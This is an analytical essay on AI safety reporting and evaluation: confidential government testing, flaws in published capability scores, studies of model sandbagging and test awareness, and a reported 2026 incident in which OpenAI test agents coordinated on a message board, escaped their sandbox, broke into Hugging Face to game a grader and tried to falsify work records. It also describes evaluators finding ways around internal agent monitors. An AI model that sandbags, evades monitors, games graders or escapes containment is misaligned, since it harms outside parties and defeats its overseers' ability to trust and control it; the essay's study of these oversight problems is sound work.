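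The Defense Production Act let officials check the answers by demanding records, inspecting a company's premises and taking testimony under oath. They generally could not publish information that a company had asked them to keep confidential, and an official who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to a year.

A company's staff faced the same sentence, or a fine of up to $10,000, for wilfully refusing to report, and federal law allows up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to the government. A $10,000 fine is trivial compared with the $200 million that an honest report might cost a developer. But prison is a serious threat to the manager who signs the report, who wouldn't keep the $200 million. Personal penalties can deter a lie that would still profit the company, if officials can show that the manager knew the truth, but they do little about a weak test whose results everyone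 involved believed.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never completed the rule. Some Republicans had objected that Biden was using the Defense Production Act to regulate software, when Congress meant it to help the government obtain tanks and steel in an emergency. Trump also considered the order a burden on innovation.

When Trump revoked the order, hardly anyone could judge what the government had lost, because Commerce had not published the reports. If the EPA stopped publishing its inventory of toxic emissions, people living near a factory could point to the missing figures, and researchers could show what they had learned from earlier ones. Without public AI reports, neither outside critics nor outside supporters of Trump's decision could show whether the reports had revealed a danger or been useless.

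The duty was fragile both because the reports were secret and because it rested on an executive order. Trump could have ended a public reporting requirement created by executive order just as quickly, whereas only a legislature or a court can undo a statute such as SB 53. But under a public requirement, past reports would have stayed online, and companies that stopped publishing would have had to explain why. The leading developers continued to publish system cards in 2025, although no federal law required them to.

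### Government testing by agreement

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and CAISI has since reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS.

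These arrangements differ from the other two because officials do much of the testing themselves. If a developer tells them its model scored 40% on a hacking test, they can run their own test and may get a higher score. Governments also have classified information about weapons that a developer's staff aren't allowed to see, so officials can ask a model questions that the developer couldn't write.

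The results government testers get depend on which version of the model the developer gives them and for how long. Testers who have a week with a version that refuses dangerous requests might measure 45% for a model that can score 70%. The developer could then announce that a government had tested its model, and the public might take this as confirmation of the lower figure.

The two institutes jointly published some early results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The first report covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. In both reports, the institutes warned that their testers had limited time and resources. Neither institute has to publish what it finds, so outsiders can't tell whether the published results are typical of the private ones.

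An institute that relies on developers' goodwill has reason to be careful about publishing, because a company it embarrassed could refuse it access to the next model. The federal appeals court used similar reasoning when it protected the nuclear industry's voluntary reports. The European code partly addresses this problem for outside evaluators who test models already on sale. The developer can't retaliate against them if they follow basic security rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

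Private testing has worked best for finding weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers found several ways around them, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. If the testers had published each weakness immediately, attackers could have used it before the companies fixed it.

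The developers also had good reason to cooperate, because they wanted to find the weaknesses before attackers did and could fix them without giving up a release. Discovering that a model is far more dangerous than expected can be much more expensive for a developer. One that readily lets officials attack its filters might still be reluctant to let them spend a month measuring how much its model could help someone make a pathogen. The success with safeguards is therefore weak evidence that voluntary testing would also reveal capabilities that developers had understated.

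These institutes need skilled staff as well as access. The European code's drafters praised the British institute for paying technical experts far more than usual government salaries, sending recruiters to California and hiring people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worried that such experts would go there instead of to the AI Office. As a result, the British government may have some of the best testers but no power to demand a model, while the EU has that power but may struggle to hire testers.

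In the spring of 2026, the White House was considering government review of new models after officials became concerned because of a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order that would let developers release models with serious security implications only "after they've been proven safe". The White House's June order instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to offer the government early access.

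### Mythos and the bank chiefs

Anthropic found during testing that its Mythos model could discover security flaws in software without human help. The model identified thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic briefed senior federal officials and consulted the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The company decided not to release the model to the public. It set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies supervised access so that they could repair their systems.

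On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met privately with the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan's chief executive was invited but couldn't attend. Officials issued no public statement and made no written record, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, written by Cornell Law School master's student Ovais Rehman Shah in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The press found out about the meeting later.

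Telling some companies first can protect everyone. Suppose a software company needs 30 days to fix a flaw, and its customers take another 20 to install the fix. If the finder publishes the flaw immediately, attackers can exploit it for up to 50 days. If the finder tells only the software company and waits for the fix, attackers have 20 days, unless they discover the flaw on their own during the first 30. Even a small hospital that nobody warned is safer. This is a strong argument for giving early access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make widely used software.

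The argument for briefing banks is weaker. A bank's chief executive can hire more security staff to install security patches faster, but this mainly protects the bank. A hospital, a smaller bank or an electricity company could have used the same warning. Shah would extend future briefings to other important financial institutions and to major energy and healthcare organisations.

The five banks' head start was small, since Anthropic announced the model's abilities on the same day. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic also published detailed test results before releasing the model. It disclosed, too, that its staff had used Mythos widely during the later stages of development. The advantage of the companies with access to Mythos lasted much longer, because they could look for flaws in their own systems with a tool that nobody else could buy. Shah names JPMorgan as one of these companies,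 but does not name the five banks whose chiefs attended the meeting.

Bessent and Powell could pass on a warning, but the bank chiefs had no way to test it during the meeting. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make its model sound impressive. But a security flaw is unusually good evidence because the software's maker can check that it exists.

We can't learn much about the value of confidentiality from Anthropic's candour, because the company told the public about the same capability. Secrecy mattered more for the unrepaired flaws themselves, because details of them would have helped attackers and readers didn't need those details to understand that the model was dangerous.

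If hackers break into one of the five banks, its shareholders might argue that the directors ignored a warning from two of the country's most senior financial officials. Without a written record, neither side could easily prove what the officials had said. Shah recommends that agencies give everyone who attends such a meeting a written summary, which the banks would have to pass to their boards' risk committees. The summary could stay confidential under the rules that protect bank examinations, so the public would still learn nothing from it directly.

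Officials might prefer not to keep a record of the meeting, since a court could order them to hand it over and other banks might treat it as a statement of policy. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers will write their own accounts anyway, and the agencies won't be able to read or correct them.

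## Published capability tests and the evidence of sandbagging

Outsiders who want to know how dangerous a model is usually have to start with the developer's system card. In 2025, researchers who checked some system cards against other evidence found scores that were clearly too low and conclusions that the results didn't support. They found no proof that a company had lowered a score on purpose.

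### How a test result becomes a safety rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. OpenAI and the company Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about points in making a biological weapon where lacking this knowledge would hold someone back. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time. OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign that a model may have reached its "High" threshold, at which it could meaningfully help a novice. Astra answered 63% correctly, apparently well below the threshold.

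However, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra had declined to answer many of the questions. A score of 63% is 38 right answers out of 60. OpenAI also published an adjusted score of 90%, or 54 out of 60, which counts refusals and incomplete safe answers as correct, so about 16 of the answers must have been of these kinds. Testers can also leave such questions out, as the nonprofit SecureBio did with refusals in its own tests of Astra.

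| How testers treat the 16 unanswered questions | Astra's score | Above the 80% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 38 of 60 = 63% | No |
| Left out | 38 of 44 = 86% | Yes |
| As right | 54 of 60 = 90% | Yes |

OpenAI based its conclusion on the highest figure. If it had published only the lowest, that figure would have been accurate, but Astra would have seemed safely below the threshold.

Faulty questions can also lower a score. OpenAI retired a test of AI research skills after discovering that some of its problems had no solution under the test conditions. If 10 of 50 questions are impossible, even a perfect model scores only 80% and cannot reach a threshold of 85%.

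An easy test can hide the difference between two models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The models had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the published result had hidden a real improvement. This was probably an unlucky choice of test and not an attempt to mislead, because OpenAI had disclosed which version it used and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out.

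Testers also need a "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work through tasks in steps. A poor scaffold makes a good model look weak. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that, for this reason, METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that models can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

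The developer then has to decide what score would be alarming. OpenAI's highest biological rating, "Critical", is for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the work without human help. In one test for this rating, Astra predicted how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. It scored 0.528, below the provisional threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI chose after consulting internal and external experts. Another careful company might have chosen 0.500, which Astra's score would have exceeded. Astra was further from the thresholds in the other three tests. OpenAI admits that the thresholds were difficult to set and says it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

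Finally, staff have to decide what the results mean as a whole. Astra exceeded the threshold in three of the four tests for the High rating, and OpenAI gave it that rating as a precaution. In April 2025, o3 had matched or beaten human experts in three of four biology tests and done well in the fourth, but OpenAI concluded that it was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objects that OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it.

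### Low scores, unsupported conclusions and missing reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed the STREAM reporting checklist because reports often left out what outsiders needed to judge a test's quality. Reed and colleagues used it to assess the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question from its tests, fully described the elicitation or specified what evidence would have proved its conclusions wrong.

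Google DeepMind concluded in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Its report compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test. Good answers to test questions don't prove that a model could guide someone through a real weapons project, so Google DeepMind may have been right. But because the report left out expert scores, its readers wouldn't have known that the conclusion needed defending.

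Stein-Perlman found a similar gap at Anthropic. Writing about Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had said that one of its biology tests was saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the test to rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic used the test without repeating this warning and noted that the models were below the threshold.

He also collected cases in which better elicitation or a different way of scoring had produced a much higher result:

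| Model and test | Developer's score | Higher score | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6, AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the tasks with its own elicitation |
| Google DeepMind model, AI research tasks | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | The company later gave the model several attempts |
| Meta model, one set of cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers improved the elicitation |

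Anthropic reported that the next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 on the same research tasks. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's results for the older model was therefore ten times the improvement from that model to Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

Google DeepMind's two figures could both be accurate. If a model scores 0.6 on one attempt and zero on three others, its average is 0.15 and its best result is 0.6. The best result matters more when a user can easily tell which attempt worked, as a hacker can by running the program, but the average may matter more when each failed attempt takes months of laboratory work.

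Stein-Perlman calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The table therefore can't show how far a typical score falls short. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities turned out to be right, although the test behind it was nearly worthless.

These comparisons show that some published scores poorly estimated what the models could do, but weak testing is enough to explain the errors. Google DeepMind corrected its own figure, which a company trying to hide the result would be unlikely to do. The reviewers worked mainly from published documents and lacked the internal records that could prove that a developer sandbagged.

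Some developers published their reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Reports on models that anyone can download often give little detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that their safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. The amount of safety information depended more on who developed a model than on how many people downloaded it.

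A late or missing report isn't evidence of a bad result. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers suggests that such gaps can persist even when California law requires publication.

### When a company gains by reporting danger

Developers have a reason to report low scores because safeguards are expensive, but they also have a reason to report high ones because a striking capability can attract investors and customers. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the claims were false, but it means readers can't assume that a developer reported a high rating honestly.

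On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a conclusion its staff had reached the night before. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

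Astra got a perfect score on a test of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

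OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that the copy it attacked lacked some of the official version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and at first limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It still released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI separately paused training for two weeks in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. After that incident, it would have found a low cyber rating hard to defend.

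The capability also had commercial value. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI advertised the model as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity, among other fields. In November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised product for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes.

The security company Irregular, which also tested Astra, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't refute OpenAI's rating, because Irregular may have put less effort into each target than OpenAI, which let Astra run up to 64 helper agents for many hours. But the public evidence that Astra can break into "many" protected systems is thin, since it covers only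 one browser and one operating system. As with Mythos, the best support may come from the software's makers, who can confirm the flaws.

Reports about biology are a better test of candour, because a high score there brings little commercial reward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models. OpenAI also chose to use Astra's 90% score, even though it made the model look more dangerous. These admissions are evidence against the idea that developers always understate danger. However, OpenAI already had safeguards for earlier models rated High, so another High rating added little burden. A Critical biological rating would probably have been far more burdensome, and Astra remained below every threshold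 for that rating.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A company's published score can also be low because the model itself held back, which is known as sandbagging. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while doing well on others. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that some models deliberately failed an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. In both cases, researchers set up the situation to produce this behaviour, so the results show that models can sandbag but not that any model has done so in a real safety test.

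In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch a sandbagging model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team trained two models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt included a password, so that it could prove they had the hidden ability. It also prepared three harmless models with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

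In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from random guessing.

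Training was much better at restoring a model's performance than at showing whether it had been sandbagging. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But testers can measure what a model can do without knowing why its score was low, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training when they test for dangerous capabilities.

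The result is encouraging but narrow, because both sandbagging models came from the same original model and the tests had clear right answers. A model that began underperforming on its own might resist the training, or might be easier to detect because it wrote down its plan. Outside evaluators can't use the method if they can only send questions to a model.

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) adopts a classification from Needham's team, in which models can recognise a test by remembering a well-known one or by reasoning about why someone would ask such a question. Larger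 models tend to be better at recognising tests.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

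Recognising a test doesn't have to change the result. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Apollo was also looking for bad behaviour, which a model can avoid without giving up anything, whereas a model that hides a capability has to answer questions wrongly on purpose, consistently enough to look like a weaker model.

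When OpenAI researchers told Astra to underperform, its accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69%, enough to put it under a hypothetical threshold of 75%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed deliberately. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It found no sign that Astra had sandbagged without instructions, but weak detection makes that finding less reassuring.

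### Why disclosure rules can't correct a model

Developer sandbagging depends on the company's incentives, so a disclosure rule or a larger fine can change it. Neither makes much difference when the model lowers its own score and the company reports that score honestly. If the model holds back whenever it recognises a certain test, a regulator who repeats the test and an academic who reproduces it from a published description will both get the same low score, which would make everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

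A regulator could require developers to train a model on a few correct answers before accepting a low score. It could also compare test results with the model's performance in real work. A model that fails a hacking test but repairs difficult security flaws for the company's engineers should be re-examined. Both checks require access to the model or to internal records, whether the final report is public or confidential.

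A dishonest company can also use sandbagging as an excuse. If an outside team later gets a much higher score, the company can say that the model deliberately underperformed in its own staff's tests. Detailed test records would help settle this by showing whether the staff had tried the obvious ways to raise the score.

### Publishing the test without spoiling it

Nobody outside a company can check a test they have never seen. Outsiders found the problem with o3's virology score because OpenAI had disclosed the form of the test. They noticed the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results because both had published scores for the same model. OpenAI found errors in the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a cyber test, and reported an improvement to its maintainers.

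If a developer publishes its test questions, the answers may end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, as OpenAI suspected had happened with Astra's perfect score. On a test for dangerous capabilities, an inflated score can raise a false alarm. This is usually less harmful than false reassurance, but it still undermines the test because a company can dismiss a worrying result by blaming contamination.

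Publishing a test could also make scores on it too low. A model may recognise a famous test more easily than a new one and deliberately underperform. A company could also train its model to refuse or fail the published questions, much as banks can tailor their assets to a published stress test. Some questions about weapons are also dangerous in themselves.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the questions secret and publishing the test conditions, such as how many attempts a model had, which tools it used and how the testers counted refusals. Reed and colleagues suggest adding one example question, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes showing trusted outside evaluators progressively more, up to full internal reports and transcripts.

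Readers also need to know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. OpenAI's disclosure that Apollo had only three days is useful because readers then know to give the result little weight.

A complete report can still describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of rigorous testing. A company could truthfully fill in every field after a quick test with a short prompt and no tools.

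## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and evaluators inside AI companies

Developers write system cards about models they plan to release. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release led a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model was taking an internal hacking test at the time. The public learned about the attack in stages from Hugging Face, OpenAI and three outside investigators whom OpenAI let into its offices.

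### What happened, and who knew about it

In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

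Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions and clues about how OpenAI would mark the test. Most had already worked out the hidden data but wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had got it. Because there was no such check, the break-in could not have improved these agents' scores.

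OpenAI set out most of this timeline in a technical report on August 26:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | Security staff trace an alert to the hacking test and its message board, but let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 4–7 | Agents overload the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's incident leaders, who don't realise that agents are cooperating |
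| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent attacked it | The public |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI describes the warnings from May and June | The public |

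On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. A confidential report can contain only information that reaches the person writing it. If a state official had asked OpenAI's leaders in confidence on July 10 about recent problems, they could honestly have described a compromised service that they had since rebuilt. They would have left out the message board because they didn't know what it meant.

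OpenAI's first public account was also less complete than its later one. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and didn't mention the warnings from May and June. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and concerned OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could have concluded that OpenAI had noticed the attack by itself. OpenAI did call these findings preliminary and promised more.

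Outsiders pressed OpenAI to publish the full account it had promised. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, said the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). The full account followed four weeks later. Public pressure may have made it more thorough, but OpenAI had already planned to publish one.

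### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody, and the financial damage was limited.

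The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through them in July:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether this had happened, because nobody had said whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.
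- The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met, since ExploitGym tests hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes tests like this one.
- The incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack was so far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

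Sixteen days after the hearing, the outside investigators reported that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own work. The agents had succeeded, in places and on a small scale, in about 7% of the records examined. OpenAI reported the same day that no attempt it had seen had affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. The agents had tried to deceive, but their target was apparently an automatic grader, not OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The case for requiring a report was therefore stronger in late August than when Snow spoke, though still debatable.

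Officials could properly assess the deception condition only after the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. New York and Illinois use California's definition, so their laws have the same gap. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and safeguard failures, even if nobody was harmed.

If SB 53 had applied and its 15-day reporting period had started on July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. If the law had instead covered any escape from a test environment and required OpenAI to report what its team saw in late May, the state would have heard by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. It would still have had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests.

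OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but it hasn't said publicly which ones. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Disclosures, subpoenas and the next incident

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Badly configured test environments had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had not noticed at first. In August, the press reported a similar incident involving a Meta model. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents.

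OpenAI asked in August for a stronger SB 53, but it still faced investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into the break-in and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, among other things. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly.

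These inquiries might discourage other companies from coming forward. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a developer $40 million in lost business, while getting caught hiding it would cost $200 million. Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If disclosure also brings $60 million in legal costs, it is cheaper only if that chance is above 50%. Officials could lower the threshold back to 20% by raising the cost of a discovered cover-up to $500 million, or by going easier on companies that come forward, as the FAA does with pilots.

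OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of how companies behave when they could keep quiet. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so a cover-up would probably have failed. Anthropic's disclosure may be better evidence of candour, if the victims hadn't noticed the intrusions. But the Anthropic and Meta incidents became public before the news of the subpoenas, so they can't show whether the subpoenas discouraged disclosure. If companies start hiding incidents, outsiders may not find out for years.

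Bonta also had good reason to use a subpoena. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records and received little. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company responded to the attack. An outsider may need legal powers to establish why staff let the test continue on June 27.

### What evaluators can see from inside

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. The same day, agents inside OpenAI took control of the shared service they were using to exchange messages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The timeline supports this conclusion, though Apollo has an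 interest in it because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. GPT-5.6 Sol powered only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and almost all the others used the internal model.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company, so they can see confidential material and then publish their conclusions. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators test internal systems, question staff and read internal documents, so that they can compare what they find. For example, if a company says its monitors watch 95% of its agents' work, an evaluator could try to get past the monitors, ask the engineers what is in the other 5%, and check the logs for missed incidents.

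METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, after an Anthropic employee proposed it. One METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One could have hidden an agent's work from the monitors, and METR considered it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it. The review covered only part of the monitoring, and METR's report describes no procedure for what to do if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem.

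The OpenAI investigation was a response to an incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI's first post had described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions.

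OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the first warnings in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response to the incident. The investigators couldn't run their own tests on the internal model or search the company's infrastructure data directly. But OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps.

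The investigators also had far more material than they could read. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. Each investigator would have had to read 72 records a day to finish them all during their six days on site. They relied heavily on AI models to do the reading, particularly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and one of its summaries played down an agent's plainly malicious act. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

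### What evaluators may publish

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication. Applied to the OpenAI investigation, they would have told the public different amounts:

| What the evaluators publish | What the public would have learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that there had been an investigation |
| A statement that the review took place | Who investigated OpenAI, when and for what purpose |
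| A summary | The main findings and recommendations, and the limits on the investigators' access |
| A detailed report | The evidence and reasoning as well, so that readers could check the conclusions |

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. A bare statement could even do harm if people took it to mean that the company had passed. They would let the company redact sensitive information, but not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed similar limits, under which a company could remove material that is commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else.

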